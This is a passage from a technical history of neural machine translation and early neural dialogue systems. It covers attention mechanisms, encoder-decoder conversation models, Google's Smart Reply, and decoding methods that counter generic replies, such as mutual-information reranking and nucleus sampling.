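The summary vector has the same size whether the source has five words or fifty. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) showed how much this could reduce translation quality. Its encoder-decoder scored 20.99 BLEU on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on the whole test set, while Moses scored 32.00 and 33.30 respectively. One long English sentence was about reconciling access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The model's French translation was fluent, but it was about children's rights and a company that collects blood. Cho and colleagues thought it likely that the vector had too little capacity for a long sentence, so the network dropped some topics to keep others.

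The model had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, however, which could also explain its trouble with longer ones. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, tested this by training models with and without attention on the same data, first with a limit of 30 words and then with a limit of 50. All the models had a vocabulary of 30,000 words in each language, so the table also gives scores for the test sentences that contain no other words:

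| English-French system | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, known words only |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Encoder-decoder, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Training on longer sentences helped the plain encoder-decoder, but it still did worse than the attention model trained only on short ones. Its score fell sharply as sentences got longer, while the score of the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not fall, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one test sentence, a doctor may admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain model's translation began well but ended with "based on his state of health",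 whereas the attention model translated the whole sentence correctly.

Sutskever and colleagues, however, reported no difficulty with long sentences even though they used a single vector. Their vector was larger and they reversed the word order of the source sentences, so the severity of the bottleneck evidently depended on the design. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a deeper encoder-decoder that outperformed theirs at nearly all sentence lengths, but on long sentences even this model did worse than its counterpart with attention.

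### How attention works

With attention, the encoder keeps one vector for each source word instead of a single vector for the whole sentence. In the design of Bahdanau and colleagues, one recurrent network reads the source forwards and another reads it backwards. Joining their hidden states at position j gives the encoder vector h_j, which describes the word at that position and the words around it.

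Before writing output word i, the model gives each source word a score that depends on its vector and on the decoder's latest hidden state, s_{i−1}. It turns the scores into weights with softmax and uses these to average the encoder vectors:

e_ij = vᵀ tanh(W s_{i−1} + U h_j)

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The first line is the additive score, which a small neural network computes with weights v, W and U. Here v is a list of learned weights, not the summary of the sentence as before. The second line is the softmax, which makes the weights α_ij positive and add up to 1. The third line gives the attention vector c_i, which the decoder uses along with its own state and the previous output word to predict the next word. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the attention weights can be trained with the rest of the model, and nobody has to label which source words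 matter.

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler scores. The simplest is the dot product, which multiplies the matching elements of the two vectors and adds up the results:

score(s, h_j) = s · h_j

"Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation" (2015) computes the attention score from the decoder's current state instead of the previous one. Its dot-product score has no weights of its own and is quick to compute, but the decoder and encoder state vectors must have the same length, and training has to make their elements comparable. The general score relaxes these requirements by putting a matrix of learned weights between the two vectors.

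Suppose that the encoder has turned "i miss you" into three vectors of two numbers each, and that the decoder's state is (0.5, 2). The dot-product scores and the weights are then:

| Source word | Encoder vector | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.08 |
| miss | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.35 |
| you | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.57 |

The fourth column adds up to 21.22, and dividing each entry by this total gives the weights. The attention vector is 0.08 × (1, 0) + 0.35 × (0, 1) + 0.57 × (1, 1), or about (0.65, 0.92). The decoder's state changes for the next output word, and so do the weights. If the state were (2, 0), "i" and "you" would each get a weight of 0.47 and "miss" only 0.06, and the attention vector would be about (0.94, 0.53).

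Attention takes more computation than a single summary vector because the model scores every source word for every output word. A 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation requires 900 scores. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this acceptable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might limit the method elsewhere. Luong and colleagues tested local attention, in which the model predicts a position in the source and then scores only the words within ten places of it.

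### The results that made attention standard

The first attention models scored lower than some systems without attention. On English-French translation, the best single LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues had a BLEU score of 30.59, compared with 28.45 for the best attention model of Bahdanau and colleagues, though the LSTM had a much larger vocabulary. An ensemble of five of these LSTMs scored 34.81, above the phrase-based system's 33.30 but below the 37.0 of the best translation system of 2014.

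Luong and colleagues provided stronger evidence for attention by adding it to the kind of network Sutskever's team had used, with four LSTM layers and reversed source sentences. On English-German, attention and two refinements raised the BLEU score from 14.0 to 19.0. The first 2.8 points came from computing the weights from the decoder's state alone, without comparing it with the source words. Feeding information about earlier attention choices into the next step raised the score to 18.1, and switching to the dot product then added only 0.5. Much of the early gain thus came from giving the decoder direct access to the encoder's vectors, even though it chose among them crudely.

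On the 2015 English-German test set of WMT, an annual translation competition, a combination of eight such models scored 25.9, one point more than the best earlier system. From German to English, the models' best score was 24.9, well below the 29.2 of Edinburgh's phrase-based system.

*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) describes attention models entered in eight translation directions. Among systems trained only on the competition's own data, human judges ranked them first or joint first in seven. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that its model made about 60% fewer translation errors than the company's phrase-based system on several major language pairs. By then dialogue researchers were using encoder-decoders too, although most messages are much shorter than the sentences on which attention had helped the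 most.

### Attention as soft alignment

Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted the attention weight α_ij as the probability that the model had translated target word i from source word j. They called this a soft alignment, in contrast to the fixed links of statistical word alignment. When their model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weight was on "Area" first, then "Economic", then "European". Soft weights can also cover several words at once. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", for instance, a system needs both English words to choose the right form of the French article.

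Luong and colleagues checked this interpretation against 508 English-German sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. They took the source word with the largest weight as the match for each target word. The error rates were between 0.34 and 0.39, close to the 0.32 of a standard alignment program even though the models were not trained on alignments. However, the single model with the lowest error rate did not have the highest BLEU score. Koehn and Knowles later found that attention can "dramatically diverge" from word alignment. One reason, according to *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017), is that the weights also fall on surrounding words that influence the translation but are not its source.

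Reading the weights as an alignment assumes that each target word has a source. In *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model*, Cohn, Hoang and colleagues (2016) built four more specific assumptions from older alignment models into attention: corresponding words tend to appear in similar positions in the two sentences, neighbouring target words usually come from neighbouring source words, each source word accounts for a fairly predictable number of target words, and the links should be the same whichever language is the source. These additions improved the model's translations in tests on difficult languages with little training data.

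Ritter and colleagues' Twitter data violate most of these assumptions, as their trouble with word alignment showed. A reply such as "easier question please" has no word-by-word links with its message. Softmax would still spread a total weight of 1 over the source words, so a plot of the attention weights would look like an alignment even though there was nothing to align. But the model doesn't need the weights to be an alignment. Training adjusts them only to help predict the next word, which they can do by picking out the message's topic or tone.

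### Attention without recurrence

A recurrent network has to process words one after another, which makes it slow to train on long sequences. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and called the resulting encoder-decoder the transformer. In self-attention, each word's vector is updated with a weighted average of vectors from the same sequence, and the decoder also attends to the encoder's output as before. The weights come from dot products divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, which keeps the scores from growing too large for softmax to train well. Because attention ignores word order, the model adds a code for each word's position to its vector. In training, a layer can process all the words of a sentence at once, but in use the decoder still writes one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer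 for translation, and it scored 28.4 BLEU on English-German, more than two points above the previous best, and 41.8 on English-French after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. But self-attention compares every pair of positions, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation in this step (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

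## The first neural conversation models, 2015 to 2016

Three groups were training neural networks on conversations while translation researchers were still comparing attention models with phrase-based systems. The Microsoft Research group generated candidate replies with a phrase-based system and used a neural network to choose among them. The groups at Huawei and Google used a neural network to generate the whole reply. Google then adapted its model to suggest replies to emails, which brought the idea of treating conversation as translation into a product used by millions of people.

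### Choosing among translated replies

Phrase tables handle earlier turns poorly. Each entry would have to combine a phrase from the context with one from the message and one from the reply, and few such combinations occur often enough to give reliable counts. *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (Sordoni, Galley and colleagues, 2015) represented the earlier turn as a vector instead. The team collected 127 million three-part exchanges from Twitter, each made up of one user's tweet (the context), a second user's answer (the message) and the first user's reply. They kept 29 million of these and trained their networks on 4 million.

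They tried three ways of giving the network the context. In the simplest, they joined context, message and reply into one running text and trained a recurrent language model on it. The hidden state at the start of the reply then depends on both earlier turns, but a plain recurrent network has trouble with such long texts. In the second design, a small network turns the words of the context and the message, regardless of their order, into a single vector k. The decoder adds k at every step:

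h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + k)

Here σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The influence of k doesn't fade as the reply gets longer, because the decoder receives it again with each word. Unlike an attention vector, k stays the same throughout the reply. The third design feeds in the words of the context and the message separately, since a reply usually depends more on the message.

These networks ranked replies from other systems instead of writing their own. For each message, a phrase-based system similar to Ritter's supplied its 1,000 best candidates, and a retrieval system supplied another 1,000. The network's estimate of each candidate's probability went into a log-linear score used for ranking. Sordoni and colleagues also tested a much simpler measure, the number of words and short phrases that a candidate shared with the context or the message. They chose the score's weights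 to maximize BLEU on a separate set of conversations. To make BLEU more informative, they searched for additional replies that would suit each test message and had people rate them, which gave an average of 3.58 references per message instead of one.

| Information used to rank the candidates | BLEU, phrase-based candidates | BLEU, retrieved candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The original system's own measures | 3.60 | 1.51 |
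| The same, plus shared phrases | 3.98 | 3.41 |
| Network, one running text | 4.13 | 2.85 |
| Network, context and message together | 4.26 | 3.36 |
| Network, context and message separate | 4.11 | 3.37 |
| Network, together, plus shared phrases | 4.44 | 4.07 |
| Network, separate, plus shared phrases | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Counting shared phrases ranked the retrieved replies about as well as any of the networks did, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The differences look small because the whole range of scores is narrow. In a related test with one reference held back, replies written by people scored only 6.08 and random replies scored 0.33.

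Human judges agreed with the BLEU rankings, though their preferences were slight. They preferred the network with separate inputs and shared phrases to the original phrase-based system by 3.1 percentage points. The phrase-based system with shared phrases trailed that network by 1.5 points and human replies by 13.6.

In one example, the first user asked "how's the book?!" and the second answered that it was good but they were only halfway through and bored. The system replied, "that's good! i have the book but i'm bored too." The second user's message didn't contain the word "book", so the earlier turn evidently influenced the reply. Longer replies often contradicted the conversation or themselves. After a user had said they were angry and received sympathy, the system, replying as that user, wrote "i hope so too, i'm not angry!!"

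### An encoder-decoder for Weibo

In *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, Shang, Lu and Li (2015) replaced the phrase-based system with an encoder-decoder that generated comments on Weibo posts. They cleaned their data in much the same way as Lu and Li had for the earlier Weibo retrieval system they built with Ji. The resulting 4.4 million pairs contained only about 220,000 different posts, with an average of 20 comments per post. The model was therefore trained on the same post repeatedly, with a different comment as the correct answer each time.

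The posts contained about 125,000 distinct words and the replies about 680,000. Shang and colleagues gave posts and replies separate vocabularies of 40,000 words each, as if they were two languages.

They compared three encoders. The global encoder passes only its last hidden state to the decoder. The local encoder keeps a vector h_j for each word of the message and uses the attention method of Bahdanau and colleagues. The hybrid encoder runs both networks and attaches the global summary, g, to every local vector before averaging. Because the attention weights add up to 1, averaging leaves g unchanged, and the attention vector for reply word t is:

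c_t = [Σ_j α_tj h_j ; g]

The semicolon means the two vectors are joined end to end, so the decoder receives a fixed summary of the message and a weighted average that changes with each word it generates. The summary also helps determine the weights, which is useful when a word's importance depends on the rest of the message. When Shang and colleagues trained both encoders together from the start, the global one tended to contribute too little, so they trained the two separately before combining them.

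They considered neither BLEU nor perplexity suitable for judging replies. Instead, they had five people with at least three years' experience of Weibo score replies to 110 test posts, imagining that they had written each post themselves. A suitable reply earned 2 points. A reply that was very general, or made sense only in a particular situation, earned 1, and one that was ungrammatical, illogical or irrelevant earned 0.

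| System | Mean score | Suitable | Neutral | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid encoder | 1.156 | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% |
| Local encoder (attention) | 1.065 | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Retrieval | 0.984 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Global encoder | 0.969 | 34.0% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| Statistical translation | 0.313 | 5.6% | 20.0% | 74.4% |

Attention improved on the global encoder (p = 0.02). Only the hybrid model was clearly better than retrieval, and the global encoder was no better than retrieval. But this retrieval system was a much stronger baseline than the two that Ritter and colleagues had used. It ranked replies by 14 measures, following Ji and colleagues.

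Retrieval and generation also failed in different ways. When a user wanted to enjoy the nice weather with "some cute guys", the retrieval system returned a comment addressed to someone called WenShan. The neural models rarely produced such details and tended to give general replies. When another user had a high fever every New Year's Day, the retrieval system returned "High fever", while the hybrid model wrote "Get well soon and stay healthy!"

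Shang and colleagues also had the hybrid model produce five replies to a user's post about their first day as a vegetarian. One encouraged the user to keep going and another questioned the diet, but a third was an advertisement: "Would you like to live long? If so, follow me on Weibo." The filter used to remove advertisements from the training data had presumably missed some.

### How much better than statistical translation?

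Shang and colleagues considered statistical translation "intrinsically unsuitable" for conversation because a reply doesn't mean the same thing as the message it answers. Their encoder-decoder learned from the same pairs of messages and replies, but it didn't need to match individual phrases in the message with phrases in the reply.

The score of 0.313 is also weak evidence against phrase-based translation. Shang and colleagues used Moses with its default settings, adjusting only the weights on 3,000 pairs. They pointed out that Ritter's method of finding phrase pairs had done only slightly better than standard alignment. But both systems in that comparison had Ritter's fixes for parroting, which default Moses lacks. The Weibo test therefore shows that ordinary translation software handles conversation badly, but it didn't test a version adapted to the task.

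*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) offers a fairer comparison, using the Twitter test set from Sordoni's experiments. The adapted phrase-based system scored 3.60 BLEU, or 4.44 when a neural network ranked its candidates. An ordinary four-layer encoder-decoder that generated its own replies scored 4.31 with beam search and 4.51 with greedy search, despite having less than half as much training data. By this measure, it beat the phrase-based system alone but only roughly matched the version with neural ranking. It also received the previous turn, unlike the original phrase-based system, which may explain part of its advantage.

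### Helpdesk chats and film subtitles

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) applied the translation model they had built with Sutskever to conversation, making few changes. They first trained it on IT helpdesk chats, which were about 400 words long and clearly showed who had written each message. A one-layer LSTM trained on 30 million tokens reached a perplexity of 8, compared with 18 for an n-gram model.

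In one test, a user had trouble with a VPN, which gives remote access to a company's network. The model generated questions about the operating system, the error message and whether the user was at home, then gave a link to a web page about VPN access. The user reported that the connection worked. In another chat, the user had already said that the computer ran Linux, but the model still generated the question "is it windows xp or windows 7?"

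To model conversation on any subject, Vinyals and Le trained a two-layer LSTM on 62 million sentences (923 million tokens) from OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film and television subtitles. They treated each sentence as a reply to the one before it. The LSTM's perplexity was 17, compared with 28 for a model that counted sequences of up to five words. This difference doesn't show how much the LSTM learned about replying. The counting model can look back only four words, so the LSTM could have predicted subtitles better just by making better use of the earlier words in the same sentence.

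Some of the answers from Vinyals and Le's model were sensible. When a user wrote "my name is david" and asked for the name, the model answered "david". It also answered correctly that a cat has four legs and cannot fly. But it said that a spider has three legs, a centipede has eight, and ten minus two is seventy-two. It replied "i'm a lawyer" to "what is your job?" but "i'm a doctor" to "what do you do?". Vinyals and Le reported that most of their sample questions did not occur in the training data, so the model was not simply looking up the answers.

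They also compared the model with CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they described as rule-based. Four judges saw the answers of both systems to each of 200 questions, and Vinyals and Le counted a result when at least three agreed:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Neural model preferred | 97 |
| CleverBot preferred | 60 |
| Tie | 20 |
| No agreement | 23 |

The judges could not agree, for instance, on which system better answered "What's thirty plus forty?" The neural model answered "Sixty?" and CleverBot answered "What should we talk about?" The neural model did better overall, but Vinyals and Le had picked the questions. The comparison also covered single answers rather than conversations, so it would not have penalized a system for claiming to be a lawyer in one answer and a doctor in another.

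### Attention made little difference on subtitles

Vinyals and Le also tried adding attention to the subtitle model. It brought no significant improvement in perplexity, even on the training data.

They offered no explanation, but several are possible. The subtitle sentences averaged about 15 tokens, and in translation the single summary vector had caused the most trouble with much longer sentences. The subtitle model also had 4,096 memory cells in each layer, which may have been enough to store a short message. On Weibo, where attention did help, the summary vector had only 1,000 numbers. A reply also has fewer words that correspond to particular words of the message than a translation has to its source, so there are fewer matches for attention to use.

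The two experiments also used different measures. Perplexity averages over every word of the reply, many of which are easy to predict from the words just before them. Attention could therefore make replies more relevant without changing perplexity much. Still, neither result suggests that attention mattered nearly as much for short exchanges as it had for translation.

### Subtitles without speakers

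Subtitles usually don't show which character is speaking, so Vinyals and Le assumed that the speaker changed with every sentence, although they knew this was often wrong. If a character says "I'm going home" and then adds "Don't wait for me", the model is trained to treat the second sentence as a reply to the first. Lison and Bibauw pointed out in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal* (2017) that a model may learn from such pairs to continue the user's turn instead of replying to it. Consecutive lines may not even come from the same scene or programme, according to *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019).

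This makes the perplexity of 17 harder to interpret, since some of the "replies" the model learned to predict were continuations by the same speaker. Li and colleagues also trained on subtitles but considered them potentially unreliable for evaluation, so they tested on film scripts that name the speaker of each line.

Lison and Bibauw tried to reduce the problem by giving better pairs more weight in training. They matched some of the subtitles with scripts and found 95,624 pairs in which the speaker changed and the reply made sense without knowing the characters' names. They used these pairs, about 0.1% of the corpus, to train a network to estimate the quality of the rest. With the new weights, a retrieval model picked the real reply from ten candidates 47% of the time on film scripts, up from 44%, and 56% of the time on plays, up from 52%. Human judgements of the replies were inconclusive.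 Researchers kept using the subtitles, and *Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* (2020) still made the same assumption about speakers while acknowledging that it was often false.

### Vinyals and Le's own objections

Vinyals and Le wrote that their model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They trained it to predict the next sentence, whereas people usually converse to exchange information or achieve something over many turns. In a helpdesk chat, the model got no more credit for predicting a question that led to a solution ten turns later than for predicting any other question the specialist asked.

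They also objected that nothing in the model keeps its answers consistent. The contradictory answers about its job are a natural result of training on subtitles, which contain lines by both lawyers and doctors. Each answer is plausible for some character, but the model has no single character that all its answers must fit. Vinyals and Le thought that the lack of a coherent personality would make it difficult for the model to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

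Finally, the model's only general knowledge of the world came from predicting text. It could associate "spider" and "legs" with a number without having learned the right one. Translation, which Vinyals and Le called an easier task, largely avoids these difficulties because the source sentence determines what the output should mean. A translation system can correctly translate a false statement, and it doesn't need to give consistent answers about itself, such as what its job is.

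### Smart Reply

Google's first product based on this work avoided many of these problems by limiting the output to short, approved replies. Smart Reply, launched in November 2015 in an email application called Inbox, offered the user three replies. The user could send one immediately or edit it first, so a bad suggestion did little harm. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes an early prototype that suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything, because this was a common reply in the training data. The engineers corrected for this by taking into account how common each reply was in general.

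*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the finished system. Before looking for replies, the system runs a fast neural network that estimates how likely the recipient is to answer the email from a phone. The network uses the words of the email and information about the sender, such as whether the recipient has answered them before. This filters out emails such as newsletters and those that need a longer answer. The system suggested replies for only about 11% of emails.

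For these emails, an LSTM like that of Vinyals and Le estimates the probability of possible replies. Its perplexity was 17.0, compared with 31.4 for a model that counted word sequences. But the most probable reply wasn't always one Google wanted to suggest, because real emails contain replies such as "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Banning individual words would not have removed all of these, so the engineers built a set of acceptable replies in advance.

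The engineers started with a few million sentences that were common in users' emails and grouped them by purpose, such as thanking someone or declining an invitation. They defined about 100 groups by hand, with three to five examples each. A program then added other sentences that shared words and phrases with the examples, and proposed new groups for sentences that didn't fit. People checked the best examples in each group. For privacy reasons, the engineers could not read individual emails and saw only anonymized sentences that many users had written.

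The system uses beam search because scoring every approved reply for every email would have taken too long. The search discards any partial reply that does not begin an approved one. If the only approved replies beginning with "I can do" are "I can do Tuesday" and "I can do either", the search considers only "Tuesday" and "either" after those three words, however probable other words are. 93% of the time, a search with a beam of 16 found the same best reply as scoring the whole set.

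The three most probable replies often meant the same thing, so the system grouped replies by meaning and allowed only one from each group. The LSTM also strongly favoured positive answers, so if the leading suggestions included a yes but no refusal, the system searched again among the negative replies and put the best one in third place. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". When Kannan and colleagues turned off these variety rules, users clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often.

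Many email replies are predictable even without reading the email. In tests on emails whose real reply was in the approved set, a list of the ten most common replies contained that reply 32% of the time. The top ten from the LSTM, which used the email's text, contained it 48% of the time.

By 2016, users were writing 10% of their mobile replies in Inbox with the help of Smart Reply. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) put the share at about 12% the following year. These figures show that the suggestions were useful for short emails, but not that the model could hold a conversation.

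Smart Reply only selected from a fixed set of replies, so it didn't need a decoder that could write new sentences. In 2017, Google replaced the encoder-decoder with a system that turns the email and each approved reply into vectors and picks the replies whose vectors have the highest dot products with the email's. It can calculate the reply vectors in advance. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, report that users clicked on the new system's suggestions 4% more often than the old system's, and that response time fell to 1% of the old system's.

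The new system had the opposite problem with common replies. Its training contrasted each real reply with wrong ones picked at random. Common replies often appeared among the wrong ones, so the system favoured long, overly specific replies. When Henderson and colleagues gave common replies a bonus, an early version went from 67% to 88% of the old system's click rate. For the question "Did you manage to print the document?", the bonus changed the first suggestion from "It's printed" to "Yes, I did".

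## Generic replies and their causes, 2015 to 2019

The encoder-decoders of 2015 gave the same few answers to very different messages. Li and colleagues trained one on film subtitles, and its top answer to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." Four sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's replies in the subtitle experiment. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", so the model used such generic replies far more often than the characters in the films did.

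### Why the likeliest reply is dull

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, compare six replies to the message "I would add Metropolis to the list" with two French translations of it. Two replies praise the film, and others mention its background art or director, or ask whether it comes from a book. The translations, "J'ajouterais Metropolis à la liste" and "Je voudrais ajouter Metropolis à la liste", mean almost the same thing. In dialogue, one message has many good replies that differ in meaning, which is called the one-to-many problem.

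Dialogue researchers adopted translation's practice of searching for the most likely output, which can favor generic replies. Suppose that people answer a certain message with ten specific replies, each 8% of the time, and with "I don't know" the other 20%. Although 80% of the answers are specific, "I don't know" is the most likely single reply, so a program that always returns the most likely reply will give it every time. A translation model also divides its probability among different wordings, but this does no harm because any of those wordings has the right meaning.

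In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, the average log probability per token in reply to "What is your name?" was −0.91 for "I don't know." and −1.55 for "My name is Robert." The second score is low partly because the model splits the probability among "My name is Robert", "My name is John", "My name's John" and answers with every other name.

In the example with ten specific replies, the model's probabilities are exactly right and the only problem is the search. But a model could also learn the wrong probabilities, for instance by giving "I don't know" a probability of 60% when people say it 20% of the time. A better way of choosing replies can fix the first problem, while the second requires different training or data.

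There is some direct evidence that the search made replies generic. Li and colleagues generated replies to Twitter messages from a single trained model, once with a beam of 200 and once with greedy search, which explores far fewer possibilities when looking for the likeliest reply. They measured variety by dividing the number of different two-word sequences in the output by the total number of words. Greedy search gave more varied replies, scoring 0.148 compared with 0.107 for the wide beam.

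### Penalizing replies that fit any message

Li and colleagues left the trained model as it was and changed the rule for choosing a reply. If S is the message and T the reply, the usual rule picks the T with the highest log p(T | S). They replaced this with a measure from information theory, the pointwise mutual information of S and T:

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T | S) − log p(T)

This measures how much more probable the reply becomes once the message is known. A reply that people give to everything gains little. To control the size of the penalty, they added a weight λ:

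score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Suppose that "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after a certain message and 0.01 in general, while a specific reply has a probability of 0.01 after the message and only 0.0001 in general:

| Reply | Probability after the message | Probability in general | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.9 | −1.6 |
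| Specific reply | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | 0 |

With no penalty "I don't know" wins, but any λ above about 0.15 is enough to put the specific reply ahead.

Statistical translation uses its language model to favour common sentences, whereas this method penalizes them. It therefore also penalizes good grammar, and Li and colleagues got ungrammatical replies. They found that the errors tended to come late in a reply, while the first few words largely determined the rest of its content, so they applied the penalty only to those words.

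Their second method avoids the language model. Bayes' rule gives log p(T) = log p(S) + log p(T | S) − log p(S | T). Substituting this into the score produces a term that depends only on the message. It is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it, which leaves:

score(T) = λ log p(S | T) + (1 − λ) log p(T | S)

This score is a weighted sum of how well the reply predicts the message and how well the message predicts the reply. In the example, "I don't know" makes the message only twice as probable as it is in general, while the specific reply makes it 100 times as probable. Ritter and colleagues' phrase-based score had also used probabilities in both directions.

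The program can't compute p(S | T) until the reply is complete. Li and colleagues therefore generated a long list of candidates with ordinary beam search and reranked it with a second network trained to predict messages from replies. They also added a term for length and chose the weights that gave the highest BLEU score on a separate set of conversations.

| Test set | Method | BLEU | Variety of two-word sequences |
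|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Beam search only | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Language-model penalty | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | Reranking | 5.22 | 0.270 |
| Film scripts | Beam search only | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Film scripts | Language-model penalty | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Film scripts | Reranking | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Reranking worked better on Twitter, while the penalty worked better on film scripts. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtitle model's candidates, which were nearly all generic, so there were few better replies for reranking to select.

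For each of 1,000 Twitter messages, five judges then compared the reranked reply with replies from other systems. They preferred reranking to ordinary beam search and greedy search by small but statistically significant margins, and to the phrase-based system by a larger one. However, they were instructed to favour replies specific to the conversation, which is the property the method was designed to increase. The phrase-based system's output was more varied than the reranked replies (0.351 compared with 0.270), so greater variety alone wasn't enough to make the judges prefer a system.

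Some of the new replies were clear improvements. The ordinary subtitle model's reply to "How come you never say it?" was "I don't know", while the penalized model's was "Because I don't want to hurt you". Other replies were specific but not good. When a Twitter user asked how long it took to learn a drill, the reranked reply was "Like 2 weeks ago!!" The penalized model's candidate replies to "How old are you?" included "Long."

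### Drawing replies at random

A simpler remedy is to draw each word at random according to its probability instead of searching for the most likely sentence. In the example with ten specific replies, this would produce "I don't know" 20% of the time, as often as people say it. Li and colleagues rejected the idea in a footnote because they thought researchers should find and optimize the right objective rather than add noise to the wrong one.

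Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, argued that for open-ended text the mistake is to maximize probability at all. They had GPT-2 Large, a language model from OpenAI, continue the opening words of web pages, and then computed the model's own perplexity on the results. A low value here means that the text is very predictable, and the best value is the one closest to human writing:

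| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in a repeating loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all words | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest words | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The beam-search text is already far more probable than what people wrote, so a better search would move even further from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this gap is a property of language itself, since people avoid saying what is obvious, and therefore doubt that larger models would solve the problem. They consider translation different because the source sentence leaves much less freedom in what to write, but they note that very thorough searches cause similar trouble there too.

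Sampling from all the words has the opposite fault. At each step, thousands of unsuitable words each have a tiny probability, but together they have a noticeable one. If they add up to 5%, a 20-word reply has about a 64% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. One common fix is to lower the temperature, which is the number the program divides the scores by before applying softmax. Values below 1 make probable words even more probable. Another is top-k sampling, which allows only the *k* most likely words, but no single *k* suits every position. Only a few words make sense after "how are", while hundreds do after "I went to the".

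Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, adjusts how many words the program can choose from at each step. It keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the next word from the set. Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and that a reply to "how are you" could begin with "good" (0.5), "fine" (0.3), "tired" (0.15) or any of thousands of other words (0.05 in total). The first two probabilities add up to only 0.8, so the set also includes "tired". The three probabilities become 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, and the program can't draw any other word.

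Holtzman and colleagues measured quality and variety together with a score based on how hard it is to tell generated text from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, sampling from all words 0.67 and sampling from the 40 most likely words 0.19. Nucleus and top-40 sampling exclude some words, which would have put their scores near zero even though people liked the text, so the researchers mixed in a little of the full distribution for those two methods. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why excluding improbable words works, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023). They proved that a suitable threshold can guarantee that every word drawn could really occur at that point.

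These experiments also help show whether dull text comes from the search or from the learned probabilities. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled each word from GPT-2's full vocabulary, the passages overlapped with each other slightly less than human passages did, so GPT-2's probabilities were not too concentrated on a few bland sentences, and the dullness came from the search. But GPT-2 was continuing web pages, not answering messages, and its main fault was repetition rather than "I don't know". The recurrent dialogue models of 2016 were weaker, and Serban and colleagues, who worked with them, regarded it as well known that sampling their words gave worse replies than beam search.

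### Choosing the content before the words

Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, objected to introducing randomness in the choice of individual words. A person decides roughly what to say before finding the words, whereas a model that samples word by word makes a series of small choices, each of which must fit the words just before it. They also suspected that ordinary training teaches a decoder to concentrate on the next word at the expense of the sentence's overall direction.

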